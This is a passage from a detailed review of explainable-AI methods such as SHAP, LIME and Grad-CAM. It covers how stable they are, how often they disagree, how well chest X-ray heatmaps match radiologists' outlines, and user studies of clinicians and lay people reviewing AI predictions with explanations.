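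The single run's zero may have been correct for that model, because a tree model that never splits on a feature does not use it, however informative the feature is. The simulation shows that one trained model is a poor guide to which features matter in the data, which is a serious problem for scientists. Xiang and colleagues trained models on three different splits of a well-known leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements. All three models classified their test cases perfectly, but their top three genes differed. A laboratory that followed up the genes from a single split could waste a lot of money.

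Averaging over models can hide a fault in the one a reviewer is using. Xiang and colleagues also trained 50 image models on bootstrap samples and examined their SHAP maps for a photograph of a ship. In one run, the highest score was on the water, and in another it was on the ship. The combined map mainly marks the ship. If the first map was faithful, that model relied partly on the water, a shortcut its users would need to know about. The combined map would hide this from them because it includes maps from models they aren't using.

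Changing the type of network raises the same difficulty. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's heatmaps after epoch 8 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when only its final part had been trained, with those after epoch 19, when more layers had also adapted to X-rays. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

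The heatmaps come from two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights from higher-order gradients. In the table, overlap is the area marked in both heatmaps divided by the area marked in either. Correlation compares their values across the whole map.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
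|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

The most stable network, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 cases, the overlap of InceptionV3's maps was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability claims are meaningless unless they name the attribution method, and they recommend DenseNet201 because its overlap hardly depends on the method.

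The results support the conclusion better than the recommendation. By correlation, ResNet50V2 comes first with both methods, so the ranking also depends on the measure. Overlap favours maps that colour a large area. If two heatmaps each cover 80 per cent of the image, their overlap is at least 0.6 wherever the coloured areas are. The networks themselves changed between the two points, as their AUC (a measure of how well they separate the classes) rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99. The test used only correctly classified images, so the answers stayed the same, but a network can reach the same answer from different evidence, and a changed heatmap may accurately reflect that.

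### Disagreement between methods

For their 2022 paper *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 nearly always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, but did not expect the scores to match.

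Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. They increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so little of the disagreement they found can be due to chance. The disagreement was severe for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

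On tabular data, the gradient methods fell into two groups that disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. This is expected because plain gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients covers the whole difference from a baseline. Both can be correct for the same prediction, so a reviewer who assumes they measure the same thing will mistake the difference for a conflict.

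To find out how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that rated defendants' risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. People who choose by intuition pick the explanation that seems more plausible, which may well be the less faithful one if the model has learned a shortcut.

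Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's often-quoted figure of 86 per cent who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. It is good evidence that the problem existed, but it doesn't reliably show how common these habits were, even at the time.

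Heatmaps from different methods also disagree. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 computer-vision workshop paper by Somani and Prasad, compared nine methods on the same image classifier. On a standard set of photographs, the areas marked by Grad-CAM and LIME often had an overlap below 0.4. Somani and Prasad wanted heatmaps that outline whole objects, so that other programs could learn from them. Grad-CAM did this fairly well, with an average overlap of 0.70 with the true outline, compared with 0.40 for KernelSHAP. But if a classifier recognises a bird by its belly alone, a faithful heatmap would mark only the belly and score poorly on this measure.

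The same study also combined the methods' maps, giving more weight to those that were sharply focused and agreed with the others, because a plain average tends to be blurry. On the standard photographs, the combined map had an overlap of 0.78 with the true outlines, better than any single method. On underwater photographs it had only 0.55, while Grad-CAM++ alone had 0.74. Weighting by agreement can give too little weight to the one method that is right, and it requires running all of them.

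*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different attribution methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement as a setting the developer can control. Such a model may be easier to explain, but agreement produced by training is not independent evidence that the attributions are faithful. People can also deliberately manipulate attributions, so stability and agreement are weaker evidence when the person presenting them has an interest in the result.

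### Averages, error bars and ties

Error bars show how much of a score could be due to random sampling. For a SHAP score φ averaged over *T* random samples with standard deviation σ, *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as

φ ± 1.96 × σ/√*T*

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many samples, so ranking features with close scores can take a lot of them. If σ is 0.5 and two features' scores differ by 0.01, distinguishing that difference from chance takes about 19,000 samples for each feature.

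Readers mostly care about the order of the features, and Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed tests for it in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. One kind checks a finished ranking and reports how many of the top places are statistically significant. Another keeps sampling until the top features are clear. Because it checks repeatedly and stops at the first success, ordinary significance tests would give too many false results, so it uses a test designed for repeated checking. With the error rate set at 10 per cent, at least 90 per cent of repeated runs should return the same top features. If two features have equal true scores, no amount of sampling will separate them, so the program needs a limit after which it reports a tie.

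These error bars cover only sampling randomness. They don't include variation from the choice of baseline group or attribution method, and a narrow interval does not show that a score is faithful.

Repeating the whole calculation with new baseline samples covers more of the uncertainty and is fast enough to do for a single patient. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, five runs would take less than a minute for one prediction and five days for the whole test set. Retraining takes more computation because each repetition needs a new model. Xiang and colleagues point out that ten repetitions take a hundredth as much computation as 1,000.

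Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each feature's median score, its range of ranks and how often it reached the top three. They call a feature stable if it reached the top three in at least four of five runs. They offer this rule as an illustration and have not validated it. No feature met it for the applicant with the 94 per cent risk. Savings, checking account, loan amount and credit history each reached the top three in three of the five runs. A loan officer who saw that report would know not to give any one of them as the main reason for the refusal.

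## Heatmaps checked against radiologists' markings and model errors

A heatmap can stay the same from run to run and still mark the wrong part of an X-ray. Radiologists can outline many findings on X-rays, so researchers have compared heatmaps with those outlines. Some have also tested whether heatmaps look different when the model is wrong. This matters more to reviewers, because they have no outlines to compare with.

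### Two measures of overlap

Intersection over union is the overlap measure described earlier, with a radiologist's outline in place of the second heatmap. It divides the area marked in both by the area marked in either. Because heatmaps fade gradually, the software first applies a cut-off to decide which pixels count as marked. Hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline, so it needs no cut-off.

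In a hypothetical example, two X-rays are each divided into 100 cells, and a radiologist has outlined pneumonia in 8 cells of each. On the first, the heatmap marks 20 cells, 6 of them inside the outline, so the intersection over union is 6/(20 + 8 − 6), or 0.27. The image counts as a hit because the heatmap's brightest cell is inside the outline. On the second, the heatmap marks 8 cells, 4 of them inside the outline. The intersection over union is higher, at 4/12 or 0.33, but the image counts as a miss because the brightest cell is outside the outline. The hit rate over the two images is 50 per cent.

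Heatmaps that cover too much cannot get a high intersection over union. In the first image, the score could not have exceeded 8/20, or 0.4, even if the heatmap had covered every diseased cell. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes around the areas that Grad-CAM marked and found that a typical box was 2.8 times as large as the radiologist's, which limits the score to 0.36. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model that drafts radiology reports, calls intersection over union the wrong measure for such maps, because a model can use the right region without its map tracing the lesion's border. Hit rate avoids this objection but uses only one point in the heatmap.

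### Radiologists as the standard

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) is the best-known comparison. Saporta, Gui and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how well people do at the task.

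Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, the network design used in CheXNet, generally did best. Its intersection over union was still 24 per cent lower on average than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where intersection over union was 76 per cent lower and hit rate 66 per cent lower. Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings, as expected given its coarse grid.

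A model can detect a finding well even when its heatmap locates it poorly. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the network's AUC was 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point was on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. The radiologists' hit rate was above 90 per cent. Anyone who judged the network by its heatmaps would have greatly underestimated how well it detected these devices.

Grad-CAM had a higher intersection over union than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Both can have vague borders, and radiologists draw borders differently. Qiu found that the second group's outlines were typically only 68 per cent as large in area as the first group's, although both groups had the same instructions. A large, blurry heatmap may match a generous outline better than a careful radiologist's outline does. Even for an enlarged heart, where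 the radiologists agreed most, their average intersection over union was only 0.72, so a heatmap's score means little without a radiologists' score to compare it with.

In other studies that Chapagai and colleagues cite, including Arun and colleagues (2021), several heatmap methods failed tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability (whether a newly trained copy of the same network gives a similar heatmap).

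The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists has not closed since. On 520 findings from the same Stanford collection, Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for their DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and passes information between all of them. Radiologists' hit rate was 0.888. The DenseNet's hit rate also varied widely between findings and hospitals, from 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data to 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

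Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have done no better. Their heatmaps often show attention, the weight the model gave each part of the image at some stage of its calculation. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measured how well the attention of one such model, MedGemma, covered the boxes radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays. Coverage was 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for shifted boxes and about 0.05 for randomly placed boxes. In the paper's other tests, two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers clearly beat shuffled heatmaps, so the measures could detect a good map. Heatmaps also remain poor for small lesions. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), every model marks broad areas of lung in the examples for nodules and masses.

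### Scores that a fixed position can earn

Some findings are nearly always in the same place. The heart is near the middle of every chest X-ray, so a program that always coloured the middle would match radiologists' markings of enlarged hearts well without using the image.

Qiu measured how much of a heatmap's score comes from position alone, using 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn for eight findings. For each heatmap, Qiu drew a box around the largest highlighted area, then made copies that were shifted, placed at random or centred in the image. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a lenient threshold. On a DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's boxes were correct 53 per cent of the time, averaged over the findings. The copies, which were the same size as the original boxes but ignored where the disease was, reached 36 per cent when Qiu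 used the best type of copy for each finding.

One of Qiu's measures counted a fixed box as correct for every enlarged heart, so Qiu left that finding out of the next comparison. On the other seven findings, Grad-CAM reliably beat the copies for only three or four, depending on the measure. On the Stanford images, it did so for two of eight findings by one measure and three of ten by the other. Radiologists passed the test on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison, so it is not impossibly hard. The test was somewhat easier for the radiologists because Qiu left out the few cases that only one group of them had marked.

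Scores also depend on settings that papers often omit. Grad-CAM reached an intersection over union of 0.5 on 12 per cent of the 984 boxes. When Qiu raised the cut-off for a marked pixel from 50 to 60 per cent of the map's range, that figure fell to 7 per cent, while the share that reached 0.1 rose slightly. Two papers with identical heatmaps could therefore rank the methods differently.

A team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made a similar comparison for four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, accepted the work in 2026. The team used anatomical templates, built from averaged data to mark where disease usually lies, instead of moving boxes. On typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates, according to *Медицинский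 ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps") on the Russian technology site iXBT. On atypical cases, where the finding differed markedly from the average picture, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did locate the disease in the individual image.

The result for typical cases does not prove that the models ignored the image, because a model that finds pneumonia in its usual place and a model that guesses that place will produce much the same heatmap. Their heatmaps will differ clearly only in unusual cases. Heatmaps could also help doctors most in these cases, because doctors already know where pneumonia tends to be. A benchmark of mostly typical cases may therefore give high scores to heatmaps that add nothing to what the reviewer knows.

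The Hyderabad team also asked two radiologists to rate heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap with radiologists' markings, but the two raters preferred MedGemma, The New Indian Express reports. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. With only two raters, the preference could be personal taste. Still, the result shows that developers cannot assume the model with the best overlap score will produce the heatmaps doctors like best.

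When the researchers withheld diagnostic information from the models, the heatmaps became less accurate. Syed Faizan, the team's principal investigator, suggests that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. If so, a heatmap in the right place would not be evidence that the model based its diagnosis on that area.

### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

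Saporta and colleagues point out that a low overlap score has at least two possible causes. The model may rely on the wrong region while the heatmap shows this faithfully, or the model may use the right region while the heatmap misplaces it. Both faults can also occur together. In the first case, if a model depends on a hospital's marker, a faithful heatmap scores zero for overlap even though it gives the reviewer the right warning. In the opposite case, which Saporta and colleagues call the nightmare scenario, people reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

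High scores are just as ambiguous. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies a class map much like Grad-CAM's by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part of 1,000 other X-rays. A separate network produces this second map, and the classifier whose prediction PACE is supposed to explain never uses the map. PACE's boxes were correct 60 per cent of the time by the lenient measure, against 53 per cent for Grad-CAM's.

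Qiu then tested how faithful the maps were to the model by occluding the images on a 16 by 16 grid and calculating the rank correlation between the changes in the class score and the heatmap. On the DenseNet-121, the correlation was 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE. PACE also came last on two other types of network and on the Stanford images. PACE thus agreed better with radiologists but was less faithful to the model, as one would expect when half of its map comes from elsewhere. Qiu advises using PACE to find the region that contains the disease, and a plain class map to learn why the model predicted it.

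PACE's lead in overlap depends on the rule for drawing the box. PACE fell behind Grad-CAM when Qiu used either of two other rules. A correlation of 0.20 is only weak evidence that Grad-CAM's maps are unfaithful, because occlusion, like other removal tests, creates unusual images, and a heatmap that starts from 7 by 7 cells cannot closely match a 16 by 16 grid. But the difference between the methods is enough to show that the method with more overlap can be the less faithful one.

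Clinicians' ratings have the same weakness. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by severity and shows its attention as a heatmap. Experts graded 116 of these maps from 1 to 5. They gave 45 per cent the top grade and 54 per cent one of the top two. The average grade was 4.33 for fluid in the lungs and 4.03 for fluid around them. The top grade required the hottest spot to be centred precisely on the disease. The grading criteria did not cover whether the model had used that spot, so the experts measured plausibility. In a separate check of 100 cases, the model's severity ratings barely agreed with a radiologist's, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

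The lowest grade went to 27 per cent of the maps, mostly because the hottest spot was on a pacemaker lead or another device. These may be the most valuable maps in the study, because they could alert a developer that the model is using devices as a shortcut for severity, since patients who have them are often sicker. The maps could also be wrong about what the model used, and grading them for plausibility cannot show whether they are.

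### Whether a heatmap reveals a wrong prediction

A heatmap that may not be faithful to the model might still help a reviewer if wrong predictions tended to come with odd-looking maps. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by training a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. They examined 303,768 decisions by each model on new X-rays from the same hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, counting each possible finding on each X-ray as one decision.

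They summarised each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heatmap's total inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

If the chest fills 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the heatmap's total, the enrichment is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1. The comparison measure is the model's confidence, defined as how far its score was from the threshold for flagging the finding. The table gives the results for the DenseNet's flags. Each error-detection figure is the probability that the measure is higher for a randomly chosen correct flag than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

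| Site | X-rays | Flags that were wrong | Error detection, heatmap | Error detection, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 720 | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Heatmaps separated correct flags from wrong ones only in Hanoi, and even there the model's confidence separated them better. If a hospital in Hanoi acted only on the half of its flags with the highest confidence, the share of wrong flags would fall from 57 to 42 per cent. Choosing the half with the highest enrichment instead would reduce it to 50 per cent. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment left a slightly higher share of wrong flags than keeping every flag. The vision transformer's heatmaps performed close to chance at all three sites.

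A weak signal could still be useful if it added information to measures of confidence. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues used half of the NIH test patients to fit an error detector based on two signs of confidence, the distance from the threshold and the agreement between predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. They then fitted a second version that also included enrichment. The improvement was negligible everywhere, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 on the scale in the table. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, enrichment made the detector worse by 0.023. The detector treated concentrated heatmaps as a sign of error because predictions with such heatmaps were wrong slightly more often at the NIH, but in Hanoi those predictions were right more often.

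The mix of findings probably explains much of this reversal. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, enrichment predicted correctness about as well as guessing at both sites. If a hospital sees many cases of a finding that the model detects well and that produces concentrated maps, enrichment will appear to predict correctness there. A rule of thumb that doctors develop at one hospital, such as "trust the tight red patches", could therefore fail at another.

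The result also held for LIME and SHAP on smaller samples. Their enrichment was no better than guessing at the NIH but somewhat better in Hanoi, at 0.600 for LIME and 0.556 for SHAP. Heatmaps that ignored the model cannot explain the result, since Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both networks.

The study's main limit is that enrichment is a crude summary. It treats a map that highlights the wrong lung the same as one that highlights the correct lung, a difference a radiologist would notice at once. Fewer than 3 per cent of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, so there were few glaring failures to catch. The NIH labels were extracted automatically and contain errors, so some flags counted as wrong in that dataset were probably right. Chapagai and colleagues also note that disagreement between attribution methods might be a better warning sign, but they did not test this. Their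 study rules out one automatic check, but it included no experiment with readers and so does not show how heatmaps would affect a doctor's diagnosis.

Confidence was also only a modest guide, since a figure of 0.65 means that it ranks a wrong flag above a correct one about a third of the time. Saporta and colleagues had found that heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines somewhat better when the network was confident (a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings), and suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use in those cases. A reviewer who follows that advice has to check the confidence first, which was already a better warning sign than the heatmap.

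Heatmaps contained slightly more information about findings that the model had missed. In the DenseNet's maps, the evidence was more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for absent ones, suggesting that the model had come close to detecting the missed findings. Confidence captured most of this too, because a near miss has a score just below the threshold. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled cases from Stanford, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays for this gain.

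Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use such X-rays to reset the model's thresholds instead. At Stanford, the DenseNet flagged less than 1 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42 per cent at the NIH, although it still did fairly well at ranking X-rays with fluid above those without it. A heatmap beside each flag could hardly have revealed this problem, because the missed cases would have had no heatmap.

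## Experiments with people who review AI predictions

An attribution that fails automatic checks might still help a doctor, who may notice something in a heatmap that a measure such as enrichment misses. But the doctor may also take a red patch over the lung as confirmation of the prediction and stop looking. Researchers test which happens by showing people predictions with and without attributions and scoring their decisions.

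### What an experiment has to compare

The most informative experiments compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Many studies instead compare people who see both with people who get no AI help. If doctors do better with the AI in those studies, the prediction alone may have caused the improvement.

Researchers also have to score people separately on cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because the overall average can rise even as safety falls. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays. Doctors who see only its predictions correctly diagnose 90 per cent of those 80 and 50 per cent of the other 20, for a total of 82. Heatmaps then make the doctors follow the model more often, so they correctly diagnose 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and 35 per cent of those where it is wrong. The total rises to 83,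 although the doctors now correctly diagnose only 7 of the 20 cases the model gets wrong, down from 10. If the model were right on only 60 of the X-rays, the same change would lower the total from 74 to 71. The average therefore depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include.

Reviewers need an explanation that helps them reject more of the AI's wrong predictions without accepting fewer of its correct ones. An explanation that leads them to accept more of both has only increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

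### Clinicians with heatmaps

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in a randomised experiment. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without a model's predictions and six with them. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model with a systematic bias. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

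The clinicians had an accuracy of 73.0 per cent without AI predictions. The table shows how much the predictions changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without explanations, the biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't prove that they had no effect. But even at the top of that interval, clinicians would be about four points less accurate than if they had worked alone. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations for both models, so there is no sign that they did harm.

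In most smaller experiments, heatmaps add little to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies, describes several. In one, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the final gain could have come from having more time to think. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31 per cent were incorrect.

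Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numerical scores, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result does not depend on the flaws of any attribution method. It suggests that even perfectly faithful Grad-CAM heatmaps would not make radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

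Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI support for diagnosing breast cancer, from a simple prediction to maps of the tumour's location with confidence scores. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one, and found the detailed versions harder to understand.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation, as well as no explanation, from 1 to 5. Heatmaps scored below no explanation for ease of understanding (2.73 against 3.24), speed (2.06 against 2.64) and practical use (2.42 against 2.64), but slightly higher for completeness. A box around the finding scored better than a heatmap on all four measures, and a box with a written report did best of all. However, a box or a report does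 not necessarily show what the model relied on.

Half of the diagnoses in that study were wrong, and participants trusted half of the wrong ones. They trusted wrong diagnoses most often when these came with a heatmap. However, they saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each kind of explanation, so the X-ray shown with the heatmap may have been harder to judge. The error counts are therefore weaker evidence than the ratings.

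### Non-experts with heatmaps

An early experiment raised doubts about whether heatmaps help by revealing something about the model. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, three similar training images, or a map from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a picture and contains no information about the classifier. The researchers planned to include SHAP but dropped it after a pilot because its maps were too noisy to be useful.

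The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the images, including a third that the researchers had altered to fool it.

| Shown with the label | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

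Heatmaps gave better results when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. For everyday objects, accuracy was 80.8 per cent for the classifier alone, 84.8 per cent for people who saw only its confidence and up to 88.8 per cent for people with heatmaps. Most ordinary images have correct labels, so part of this gain may have come from people accepting labels more often. The maps of prominent objects helped about as much as the other heatmaps, which suggests that the benefit came from drawing attention to the object.

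People who saw the classifier's confidence, with or without a heatmap, did worse than the classifier alone on unaltered photographs of dogs. Few lay people can tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap over a dog's ears doesn't show them how the breeds differ. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the overlap between heatmaps and boxes drawn by people poorly predicted how well people performed with the heatmaps. Researchers use the same kind of measure to compare heatmaps with radiologists' markings.

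A much larger study of skin diagnosis scored people separately when the model was right and when it was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The model was right on ten and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the model's prediction with one of four additions: its confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early language model that can process images.

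*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The preprint from December 2025 gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's accuracy without AI:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
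| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people follow the model more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. The effect was clearest for the language model, whose explanations caused a significantly larger loss than the plain prediction when the model was wrong. Grad-CAM differed from the plain prediction by less than one point in every column, which could easily be chance.

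The overall gains also depend on the model being right on ten of the 12 photographs. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right only 60 per cent of the time, they would be slightly less accurate with any of the four displays than with no AI. People might trust such a model less, but only if they knew how often it failed.

Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since the average gain was 6 points and half the photographs showed melanoma, the gain on melanomas must have been about one point. The average overstates the gain in safety, because a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment or biopsy.

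### Physicians' accuracy and confidence

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to look at photographs of skin conditions and type in their three most likely diagnoses. Their first choice was correct 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and about 33 per cent with it.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. In the preprint, the prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first choice by about 26 points, and the language model's explanations raised it by about 18. The difference was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that explanations made them less accurate.

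Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the model's errors because of their expertise. This is difficult to judge because the physicians started out right only about one time in nine and had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's would have kept the same score. Stronger support comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Even so, the experiment cannot show that a radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time would resist a wrong prediction.

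Grad-CAM affected the physicians' confidence more clearly than their accuracy. Their confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps and with the language model's explanations, by about 3 points each. When the model was wrong, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy less closely if they saw heatmaps or similar images. This matters because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

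The language model's explanations had the opposite effect on the physicians, raising the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. The benefit persisted when the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of these explanations and thought harder about them. For lay people, the same kind of explanation made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the model was wrong. An explanation that helps trained reviewers may therefore be unsafe in an app for patients.

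### Whether the person or the model goes first

Participants in half of the groups made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Those in the other half saw the AI's prediction first, then reconsidered with it hidden. After both rounds, accuracy was about the same for the two orders. For physicians, the difference was 2 points (confidence interval −9 to 5).

Xu and colleagues still recommend that people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. They report that seeing the AI's judgment first led to worse results when the AI was wrong, and increased the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were never right when the model was wrong. Among lay people, this share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group given language-model explanations.

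This measure of deference works poorly for the physicians. A typical physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who is right 11.5 per cent of the time without help has a 78 per cent chance of getting two such cases wrong without deferring at all. For lay people, who were right about 70 per cent of the time, the chance is about 9 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants looked less skilled in both groups, but the measure makes that result almost inevitable.

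Asking for the reviewer's own diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it here is weak. It takes little extra effort in a task like this and records what the reviewer thought before seeing the prediction. Zewe also describes a suggestion that the AI should then point out other conditions to consider instead of arguing for its own answer.

### SHAP and other scores for patient data

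Experiments with patient records often measure whether doctors follow advice, because there may be no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 patients under four conditions: no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the features that most influenced the AI's recommendation. The study used simple importance scores and did not test SHAP.

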